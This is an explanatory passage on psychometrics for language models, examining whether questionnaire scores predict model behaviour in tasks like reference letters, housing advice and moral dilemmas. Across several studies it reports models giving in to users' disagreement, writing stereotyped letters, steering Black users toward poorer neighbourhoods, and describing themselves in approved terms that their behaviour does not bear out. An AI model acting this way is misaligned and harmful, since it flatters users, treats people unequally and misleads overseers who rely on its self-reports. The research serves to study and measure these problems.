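A questionnaire that does not measure a human trait in a language model can still be useful if its scores predict what the model does. Hathaway took a similar view of the items in his Minnesota inventory. For language models, researchers are usually interested in behaviour on realistic tasks, such as writing a letter or giving advice. Psychologists call agreement between test scores and behaviour in such tasks ecological validity.

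### Setting up the comparison

The researcher first chooses a task that theory links to the trait. Writing reference letters is a reasonable match for a sexism scale, because people who score high on such scales tend to rate female job applicants lower. The researcher then scores the task separately, preferably in a different format from the questionnaire. If both were multiple-choice, a model's tendency to pick the last option could produce a correlation by itself.

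Finally, the researcher correlates the two scores. A developer choosing between models needs the correlation across models, while a company that wants to know whether a new persona will make its assistant more careful needs the correlation across different conditions for one model.

Even in people, self-reports predict behaviour only modestly. Hartshorne and May found a weak link between children's moral knowledge and their cheating. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes two human baselines from later research. Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that broad traits such as agreeableness rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20. Intentions to do a specific thing correlate with doing it at about .47, according to a 2001 review by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner.

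One way to compare these figures is to ask how often the higher scorer of two respondents also shows more of the behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the probability is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

That gives 56% for a correlation of .20 and 66% for .47, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

A single act is especially hard to predict, because so much besides the trait affects it. If each act correlates at .20 with the trait and at .20 with every other act, the average of ten acts correlates at .38 with the trait. Scores on most tasks for models are averages of dozens of answers, so .20 is a lenient standard for them.

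### Letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung and colleagues paired each of their three questionnaires with a task. They compared scores with behaviour in 16 of the 17 models, because the other, Centaur, did not follow the task instructions well enough.

| Questionnaire | Task | What the behaviour score measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for Kelly and Joseph | Stereotyped difference in word use (1 = none) | 1.42 to 1.75 |
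| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black newcomers | Advantage for white users (0 = none) | 0.01 to 3.21 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, purity | Advise on 44 dilemmas | Share of advice that favours purity | .39 to .57 |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire, authority | Advise on 60 dilemmas | Share of advice that favours authority | .23 to .34 |

Each model wrote 24 reference letters for Kelly and 24 for Joseph, using the same ages and occupations for both. A program then counted words from five lists. Three lists cover qualities that people stereotypically praise in men, such as confidence and talent. The other two cover warmth and hard work, which letter writers stress more for women. For each list, the program divided the number of listed words by the number of other words in each candidate's letters, then took the ratio of the two results. If Kelly's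 letters contained 400 warm words and 9,600 others, and Joseph's contained 250 and 9,750, the ratio would be (400 ÷ 9,600) ÷ (250 ÷ 9,750), or about 1.6. The model's sexism score is the average of the five ratios.

For housing, the user says "I am a white person" or "I am a black person" and asks the model to recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. The lists cover ten large American cities. Each neighbourhood has an index based on seven statistics, including income, rent, poverty and unemployment. The behaviour score is the difference between the average index of the neighbourhoods recommended to white users and the average for those recommended to Black users.

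The advice task used 227 dilemmas across the five moral foundations, some from an existing collection and some that GPT-4o condensed from Reddit posts. GPT-4o also judged whether each piece of advice favoured a given action. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 88.

### What the questionnaires predicted

When Jung and colleagues reworded the sexism scale, models gave the same answer 41% to 74% of the time, mostly within the human range. However, the 144 people who passed the attention checks answered both versions in one sitting, so some may have remembered their first answers. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" at the end of the prompt also made little difference to most models.

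Reversing the answer options reduced consistency much more. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 1B repeated none of its answers on the racism scale, whereas random choice would have repeated about a quarter of them. A model that always picks the option in the same position would also repeat none, so Gemma's racism score probably has nothing to do with race.

The tests correlated with one another about as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at .47, valuing authority with benevolent sexism at .43, and valuing fairness with hostile sexism at −.37. With 17 models, though, all three correlations could be due to chance, since a rank correlation would have to reach about .49 in either direction to make that unlikely.

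The questionnaires did not predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. For the five moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism questionnaire but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models. One of its letters for a woman praised "her warm and generous spirit".

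A sample of 16 models cannot rule out a weak positive link of the size found in people, because a true correlation of .20 could easily come out as zero or below. But a developer relying on these questionnaires would have had no evidence that a lower score meant fairer letters.

### Are the behaviour scores any better?

A flaw in either measure can hide a correlation. The letter score does differ consistently between models, and on the reported figures, chance variation between runs accounts for only about a sixth of its variance. But the score may partly measure grammar, because the printed list of warm words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". For example, two 100-word letters might be identical except for their pronouns, with four other warm words in each. If Kelly's has "her" five times, and Joseph's has "his" four times and "him" once, the ratio for warm words is (9 ÷ 91) ÷ (5 ÷ 95),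 or about 1.9. A model without any stereotypes would then get an overall score of about 1.2, and one that used more pronouns would look more sexist.

Some of the dilemmas also match the questionnaire poorly. In one, a man's gentle dog has bitten a child, and the scoring treats advice to spare the dog as contrary to care. But one of the questionnaire's care items condemns hurting a defenceless animal, so a model could agree with that item, advise sparing the dog, and lose credit for the advice.

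Model size also complicates the comparison. Jung and colleagues found that larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire and to steer users more. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the advantage for white users rose from 0.86 in the model with 7 billion parameters to 1.83 at 14 billion, 2.66 at 32 billion and 3.21 at 72 billion. A model needs information about which neighbourhoods are rich to send white users to them. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, gave white users an advantage of only 0.01, which may reflect a lack of this information more than fairness. Larger models may also be better at identifying the socially acceptable answer on a questionnaire. If so, greater ability could lower the racism score while increasing steering, and a comparison of equally capable models might find no negative correlation.

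That would not make the large models' behaviour acceptable, because worse recommendations leave a Black user worse off whether they result from prejudice or from accurate information about American cities.

Jung and colleagues offer two explanations. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. The fixed answer scale may also distort the scores, since people mostly use models by exchanging free text. Both are plausible, and a researcher could separate them by asking the model for its opinion of the same statements in free text. If the answers stayed respectable and still failed to predict the letters, the scale would not be the problem.

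The study used only one task per questionnaire, with two genders and two racial groups. A racism score that fails to predict housing advice might still predict stereotypes in fiction. For now, the study is strong evidence against assuming that these questionnaires predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that they never do.

### Broad traits

Personality questionnaires have not done much better. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-control, then four tasks:

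- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards win points and bad ones lose them.
- In a version of the word test by Bai and colleagues, it pairs words with social groups.
- It answers factual questions, states its confidence, and later states it again on reviewing the answer.
- It answers moral dilemmas before and after a user disagrees, which shows how readily it gives in (sycophancy).

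Research on people suggests how each trait should affect behaviour. For example, agreeable people conform more. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The larger models matched more often, with 64% of links in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above chance.

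Han and colleagues then added personas and tested whether a model's scores could be used to tell that it had been given one. For the agreeable persona, a rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had been given the persona by at least 36. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on how the persona was worded. A persona meant to increase self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not the risks taken in the card game.

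This seems to conflict with the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, in which personas changed both questionnaire scores and social media posts. But posts and questionnaire answers are both written in the character's voice, while the card game and the dilemmas require choices. However, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found that describing an agent as willing to take risks mostly increased its risk-taking. That description referred directly to the behaviour the researchers measured, whereas "agreeable" only loosely implies changing one's mind about a moral dilemma.

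The design also made it unlikely that the scores would predict behaviour. Within each model, the questionnaire scores varied only because of the random seed, the temperature and small changes to the instructions. If a random seed moves a model's agreeableness from 4.1 to 4.2, there is no reason to expect the same seed to make the model more sycophantic in another conversation. Such variation cannot predict behaviour if it does not repeat, and Kocielnik and colleagues later found that it barely does. When they gave the Big Five Inventory twice under the same settings, the scores for openness correlated at .01 and those for the other traits at .10 or less.

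### Asking about the specific act

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, suspected that broad traits were the wrong thing to measure. They turned to the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people mostly do what they intend, and their intention depends on whether they think the act is good (attitude), whether they think others expect it of them (subjective norm), and whether they feel able to do it (perceived behavioural control).

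Questionnaires based on the theory specify the act and its setting. For example, respondents report whether they intend to turn cards over carefully in this game, whereas on a Big Five questionnaire they report whether they see themselves as cautious in general.

The study used 11 models and adapted the four tasks from the earlier work. Each questionnaire had two versions describing contrasting approaches to the task, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring when unsure. The two versions and 27 combinations of settings gave 54 observations for each model and task. The researchers scored how well the behaviour fitted the approach described in the questions, calculated a correlation within each model, and averaged across models. Models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation in one arm of the study, and in separate conversations in the other.

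| Task | What the questionnaire asked about | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to disagreement | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk in the card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Stereotyped word pairing | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

Across the first three tasks and all the scales used for them, the average correlation in a shared conversation was .40, not far below the .47 found in people. The highest correlation for any Big Five trait was only .06 or .07 on each of these tasks.

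The human figure shows that people with stronger intentions act on them more often than other people do, while the figure of .40 compares one model with itself under different prompts, so the two are not fully comparable. The average also hides differences between models. On the confidence task, the correlation was .97 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same developer.

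Much of the correlation comes from the difference between the two versions of the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues report that in three of the four tasks the observations form two clusters, one for each version, with no gradual relationship within them. They then paired the versions and tested whether a larger difference in stated intention went with a larger difference in behaviour. The correlation was .46 for the card game and −.02 for giving in to disagreement.

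The word-pairing result shows how a two-version design can mislead. The design can produce a strong negative correlation between a model's stated intentions and how well its behaviour fits them, even when the behaviour never changes. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort without bias at 6 out of 7 and its intention to follow quick intuition at 2, then pairs the words just as stereotypically in both cases. Its behaviour fits the unbiased approach badly and the intuitive one well, so high intention goes with poor fit. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlation differently, as a sign that models with a stronger intention to avoid bias produce more of it, as sometimes happens in people who try to suppress a prejudice. But in the paired check, which used the pairing scores themselves, the correlation was a weak .16. The safer conclusion is that models endorse unbiased sorting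 but still produce stereotypes.

### A common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues give two possible reasons why a model's self-report might match its behaviour. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both its answers and its conduct, making that tendency a common cause. The match may also come from priming, if the questionnaire and the model's answers are still in the conversation when the task begins and influence what it does next. Moving the task to a new conversation removes the priming but not any common cause.

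On this test, the link between self-reported intention and giving in to disagreement looks like priming, meaning that answering the questionnaire changed how models then behaved. The link disappeared when the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in separate conversations, because the behaviour changed rather than the self-reports. Models gave in to the user almost 0% of the time after answering questions about independent judgement, 43% of the time after questions about deferring when unsure, and 55% of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation.

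Even a questionnaire unrelated to the task had such an effect. After answering the Big Five Inventory, models gave in only 17% of the time. They also turned over an average of 13.2 cards in the card game, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire.

It is unclear whether the model's own answers prime its behaviour or the questions alone do. The correlation of −.02 in the paired check suggests that the questions are enough, because models whose answers differed more between the two versions did not change their behaviour more. A researcher could test this directly by editing the conversation before the task starts, for example by replacing a model's 6 with a 2. If the edit changed how often the model gave in, that would show that its answers matter.

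The confidence task is the best candidate for a common cause behind test scores and behaviour, because most of the correlation remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. But the two approaches in its questionnaire, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites and need different measures of success. A model could endorse the first more strongly and also happen to do better on the measure for it. Kocielnik and colleagues call this case provisional.

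Word pairing was the most stable behaviour, with a correlation of .98 between the two arms of the study. Training may well have produced both the stereotyped pairings and the refusal to endorse them, but a common cause does not make the self-report a good guide to behaviour.

When the researchers pooled all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B, which had done best in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14. Personas made self-reports much more repeatable, raising the correlation for openness from .01 to .61, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model.

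Some evidence suggests that several kinds of behaviour can have a common cause inside a model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched the activations of a model with 8 billion parameters for features that distinguish, for example, agreeable from disagreeable reactions to the same situation. Strengthening or weakening such a feature changed the advice that the model chose in everyday scenarios and its performance on a separate set of social tasks. They did not test whether the feature's natural level differs between models or affects their self-reports.

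### Comparing one model with another

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports may still help people choose between models, because the average scores of different models sometimes correlate with their average behaviour. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from 11 models and the results across eight pairs of traits and tasks were mixed. In one pair, models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, as one would expect of anxious people. In another, openness was significantly related to stereotyped word pairing, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

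In the other comparisons across models, test scores predicted behaviour poorly. Scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires were related to behaviour in the opposite direction from the one expected. Contreras found an average correlation of .09 between self-reports and human ratings of behaviour in 25 models, even with items written for models. By the formula at the start of this section, a correlation of .09 means that, of two models, the one with the higher score has a 53% chance of showing more of the behaviour.

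### When a questionnaire can replace a behavioural test

A questionnaire is enough when the answer is the behaviour that matters. If users ask a chatbot whether women are too easily offended, the developer needs to know how it will reply, and an item from the sexism scale is a fair sample of that conversation. The item would be a better sample if it used a user's wording and let the model answer freely.

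A questionnaire may serve as a quick check on a model's behaviour if its items name the specific act being checked and earlier tests on similar models have shown that the answers predict that act. Those tests must give the questionnaire and the behavioural task in separate conversations, since a deployed assistant will not normally have filled in a questionnaire before it starts work. The developer would also have to repeat the validation after further training, which can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does.

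In other cases a questionnaire can be falsely reassuring. An employer who picked a model for its low sexism score might get the one that writes the most stereotyped letters. A safety team that asked a model about independent judgement and then tested it in the same conversation could report that it never gives in to users, even though it gives in half the time when it isn't asked those questions first. A bank could tell its assistant to be prudent and find that it describes itself as prudent on a questionnaire but still recommends the same level of risk.

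Behavioural tests of this kind are inexpensive, although the usual argument for questionnaires is that they are cheap. Kocielnik and colleagues spent about $200 on roughly 103,000 requests to 11 models, including pilot runs. Designing a task and scoring it properly takes most of the effort. An employer who wants to use a model to write reference letters could have it write 48 for invented candidates, changing only the name and pronouns between the men and the women, and exclude the pronouns when counting words.

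## Writing tests for language models and reporting their scores

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving human tests to AI and write new tests for it instead. Writing a new test takes four steps: listing behaviours on which models differ, writing items about them, finding which items are correlated, and checking the scores against the models' behaviour. Contreras carried out all four, so the study is a good test of whether better items are enough.

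### Items about models' own habits

Contreras started from habits that earlier research had found to vary between AI assistants, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests, padding answers and hedging. For each of twelve topics, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five short scenarios with a choice of four replies, making 300 items in all. About half the statements on each topic were reversed, so that agreeing with them indicated less of the trait. For example, one statement on long-windedness describes giving more background than the user asked for, while a reversed one describes matching the length of a reply to the question.

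The statements describe what a model tends to do and leave out feelings and comparisons with other models. They also avoid "always", "never" and wording that asks a model to admit a fault. For example, nearly every model would disagree that it refuses requests unnecessarily, so that statement would do little to distinguish between them. A milder version describes declining requests that others might consider acceptable.

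In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. They also took the Big Five Inventory on the same five-point scale, so the answer format could not explain a difference in results between the two questionnaires.

Contreras ran a factor analysis on the first 15 runs of the 240 statements. A standard statistical rule gave 19 factors, many of them tiny. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors, chose five, and kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one of them. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every factor, and the other 15 runs produced nearly the same factors. None of the five factors was clearly related to a Big Five trait.

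### Self-description against observed behaviour

For the last step, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner and asks for thoughts. In another, an accounting department needs a name for its kickball team. Each model answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them on all five factors. Three AI judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored every reply except those from its own developer's models.

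The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | What a high scorer is like | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user's situation | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Withholds its own judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses or holds back when in doubt | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
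| Boldness | Original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers and offers of help | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so the differences between models were real, but the models' self-reports hardly predicted them. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports put it well below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports put it a little below average, but people rated it among the most guarded models.

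Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the result. Correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation for verbosity to .71 but leaves the other four between −.18 and .26. One of those four, guardedness, had the most reliable human ratings. Even for verbosity, self-reports correlated at only .12 with the number of words the models wrote.

The study therefore shows that new vocabulary alone does not close the gap between self-report and behaviour. Contreras goes further and attributes the gap to self-report itself, but the published scoring key gives a reason to doubt this explanation.

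### Contradictory statements that count the same way

Contreras wrote statements in both directions, but the factor analysis grouped them so that all the statements in a factor are scored in the same direction. Agreeing with any statement for guardedness, boldness or verbosity raises the score for that trait, and agreeing with any statement for responsiveness or deference lowers it. Some statements within a factor contradict each other. A model loses points for responsiveness if it agrees that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also if it agrees that it follows them exactly as stated. It gains points for boldness by agreeing that it speaks plainly without qualifications, and also by agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ.

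Response bias would produce this pattern. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49. The key subtracts every answer on this factor from six, so the model's average answer was 6 − 1.49 = 4.51. It agreed, mostly strongly, with a list of statements that cannot all be true of it. All the deference scores were below 2 for a related reason. The models agreed with nearly all 26 statements, many of which are flattering, such as one about re-examining the evidence when a user objects.

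A single habit of agreeing cannot explain all five factors, because some of the scores are almost unrelated to one another. But response bias could affect each score enough to hide a real link with behaviour. It could also be much of the reason the alphas are high, as on other scales without reverse-keyed items. Contreras acknowledges that agreement may have inflated the alphas and advises treating boldness and verbosity as scales without reverse-keyed items, though based on the scoring key, that advice should apply to all five factors.

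Test authors should check the balance of a scale again after choosing the final items. If two contradictory statements load on a factor in the same direction, the factor probably reflects a way of answering. Tests that involve choices need the same check. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a risk-taking test in which the model picks between lotteries A and B. The risky lottery should be A in some problems and B in others. If it is always B, a preference for that letter will look like a taste for risk.

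The scenarios might have been an alternative to the rating scale, but their scores correlated at −.07 on average with scores from statements on the same topic. The two formats therefore ranked the models in unrelated orders, which a test author using only one format would not have noticed.

### What 25 models cannot show

With 25 respondents, a correlation must be at least about .40 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The correlation for verbosity barely reaches that threshold, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The average correlation across all five factors is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. This rules out a moderate link on average, though one remains possible for any particular factor.

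The factors are also uncertain. Twenty-five models can differ from one another in at most 24 independent ways, so the data fit many different groupings of the 240 statements. The same factors appeared in both halves of the runs, but both halves came from the same models. This shows only that each model answers consistently, and another 25 models might not differ along the same lines. Most of the factors passed a harder test, which left out one developer's models at a time. Without OpenAI's four models, however, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to .61, below the usual minimum of .95 for calling two factors the same.

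### Why agreement with AI judges can mislead

AI judges cost far less than human raters, so a developer might validate a questionnaire against AI judges alone. For responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings of their behaviour, a good result by the standards of human personality research, but at only .18 with people's ratings of the same models' replies.

The judges and the models that filled in the questionnaire were both trained on human text and human approval, so they may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model with that idea will claim the corresponding habits on a questionnaire, and a judge with the same idea may give credit for replies in the right tone, whether or not users feel that the replies addressed their situation. Averaging the scores of three judges does not solve the problem, because it reduces the errors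 that differ between judges but keeps the ones they share. Shared errors can also produce high agreement among judges.

Verbosity is a clear example of such an error. The judges were asked whether a reply gave more information than the user requested, but their ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings, so the judges mostly rated length. The cause is harder to find for responsiveness, because controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between self-reports and the judges' ratings.

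The evidence for a shared idea of helpfulness is limited. The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (p = .04), but only in one test on one of five factors. On the other four, self-reports hardly matched the judges' scores either. A developer can guard against the problem cheaply by having people rate a few hundred replies and checking whether the judges' scores lead to the same conclusion.

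### Rating words instead of oneself

Tests of moral competence avoid self-description by asking about cases, and a researcher can do the same with single words. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, including how moral, how pleasant and how masculine or feminine each word is. Every model rated every word five times on each scale, which produced about 75 million ratings. The researchers then split each rating into parts:

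rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise.

The "word" part is what all the models agree on, the "model" part is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and the "model × word" part is the model's distinctive judgement of that word. Suppose the models on average rate both "gossip" and "gambling" at 3 on a seven-point scale of morality, and one model generally rates words a point higher than the others. We would expect it to give both words a 4. If it repeatedly gives "gossip" a 4 and "gambling" a 6, the extra two points for "gambling" belong to the "model × word" part.

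Distinctive judgements accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender. A model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models. This pattern is better evidence of stable differences between models than any questionnaire score so far, because a general preference for high numbers cannot produce it.

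However, the equation removes only a bias that shifts all of a model's ratings equally. A model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models do will rate good words higher and bad words lower, and the analysis will count those differences as distinctive judgements. All five repetitions use the same wording for the task, so some of the 16.9% may depend on that wording.

For morality, the method also discards each model's general level of moral ratings, which researchers may want to know. This level differed substantially between models. The differences could be response bias, or some models could really judge everything more harshly, and the scales have no reverse-keyed version that could separate the two explanations. The method can therefore show that a model is unusually severe about gambling but not that it is severe overall. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences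 between models persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict behaviour.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Another way to avoid the rating scale is to let models write freely and classify what they write. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this for political bias in *Only a Little to the Left*. They took 89 statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz whose development is poorly documented. They used the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement, and asked for a response in ten ways, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, giving 88,110 answers.

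A program classified each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the left-wing statements and again for the right-wing ones, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones, leaving out the unrelated answers. The score is

bias = (right − left) ÷ 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its left figure is .50. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right figure is −.20, and its bias is (−.20 − .50) ÷ 2 = −.35. A model that agrees with 80% of everything and disagrees with 10% gets .70 for both sides and a bias of zero. The political opposites thus do the work of reverse-keyed items.

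No model scored clearly on the right. Base models were close to zero overall, while most of the instruction-trained ones leaned left. The most left-leaning models were about halfway between the centre and the end of the scale on both economic and cultural questions, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. Scores also varied with the test and the wording of the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored further left on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. A base version of Llama 2 leaned moderately left when asked for its opinion on a statement and strongly right when asked to "please respond" to it.

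The main weakness is the classifier. Faulborn and colleagues dropped every answer that it labelled with less than 90% confidence to keep the labels accurate, which removed about a third of the data. Answers that weigh both sides are probably the hardest to classify. If they made up much of what was dropped, the remaining answers would make the models look more one-sided than they are. The models are also several generations old, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for judging current assistants.

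*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many studies of political bias use poor methods, especially those that rely on questionnaires, but argues that so many matching results must be right. That would follow if the studies had unrelated flaws, but studies that share a flaw can all be wrong in the same direction. A result from free text therefore adds more evidence than one from another questionnaire.

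### A psychiatric assessment in a system card

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an assessment by an outside psychiatrist, who talked with an early version of the model for about 20 hours. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, a method of looking for unconscious patterns and conflicts behind what a person says.

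The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good impulse control, exaggerated worry and a compulsion to be useful, and no severe personality disturbance. Based on this and a follow-up test, the card suggests that Claude's behaviour comes from a stable personality with consistent values. It predicts that Claude is likely to judge its own behaviour accurately and should be morally aware and conscientious. The card also calls the assessment exploratory and warns that its implications for real-world behaviour are hard to predict.

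The follow-up test used 475 emotionally charged or neutral prompts to measure how often a model responded with a psychological defence, such as intellectualising to escape an uncomfortable feeling. Claude Opus 4 did so in 15% of responses, Opus 4.1 in 11%, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in 4%, and Mythos Preview in 2%. The overall decline is large, but the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is fewer than ten responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, whereas Contreras's design would have ruled out a judge from the same developer. The decline could also mean that newer models have learned to talk about themselves more smoothly.

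Testing the prediction about accurate self-judgement requires evidence from behaviour, which conversations with a psychiatrist do not provide. A separate assessment in the same card compared the tasks the model said it preferred with those it chose. Among harmless tasks, the stated preferences predicted the choices only weakly. For instance, the model claimed to prefer creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on the system card of another Claude model, reaches a similar conclusion about self-reports, suggesting that that model had learned to give approved answers.

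Anthropic uses other methods to measure social bias. Another of its 2026 cards lists BBQ, the question-answering test on stereotypes, and tests of political even-handedness.

### A reporting checklist

Many of the problems with these tests can't be seen from the score alone. The table shows what a fuller report could look like, using an invented questionnaire, model and figures. The questionnaire measures sexism with 16 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A high score means agreement with sexist views.

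| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model Q, release of 14 September 2026, temperature 1, reasoning off |
| Prompt | No persona, one item per conversation, 20 versions (five wordings, two option orders, two sets of labels) |
| Runs | Five per item and version, 1,600 in total; 24 refusals, listed by item |
| Reverse-keyed items | 8 of 16 |
| Estimated response bias | −0.5 points |
| Score | 2.1 overall, from 1.7 to 2.6 across prompt versions |
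| Evidence of structure | In 30 models, forward and reverse averages correlate at −.35; no comparison with people |
| Evidence from behaviour | In the same 30 models, scores correlate at .22 with stereotyped wording in reference letters (95% interval −.15 to .54) |
| Permitted claim | This release tends to reject sexist statements under the prompts tested |

Model Q's answers averaged 1.6 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Separating the trait from response bias gives a trait score of 3 + (1.6 − 3.4) ÷ 2 = 2.1 and a response bias of (1.6 + 3.4) ÷ 2 − 3 = −0.5, which indicates a tendency to disagree. A questionnaire with only forward items would have given a score of 1.6, overstating the model's opposition to sexism because of this tendency.

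The score stays below the midpoint of 3 in all 20 prompt versions, so the permitted claim holds. That claim is limited to what the model endorses, because balancing the items does not remove answers that make the model look good. The report lists refusals by item because they may cluster on the crudest statements.

A ranking of Model Q against other models should use the corrected scores, because the correlation of −.35 implies that response bias still accounts for about a third of the variation between models in their answers, (1 − .35) ÷ 2 = .325. Model Q and its rivals would also have to answer the same 20 prompt versions. If Model Q scored lower than a rival in only 12 of them, the report should not call it less sexist.

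The evidence also doesn't show that a model is less sexist than the average person, because nobody has tested whether equal scores on this questionnaire mean the same thing in models and people. Nor does it show that the model writes fairer reference letters, because the interval for the correlation between scores and letters includes zero.
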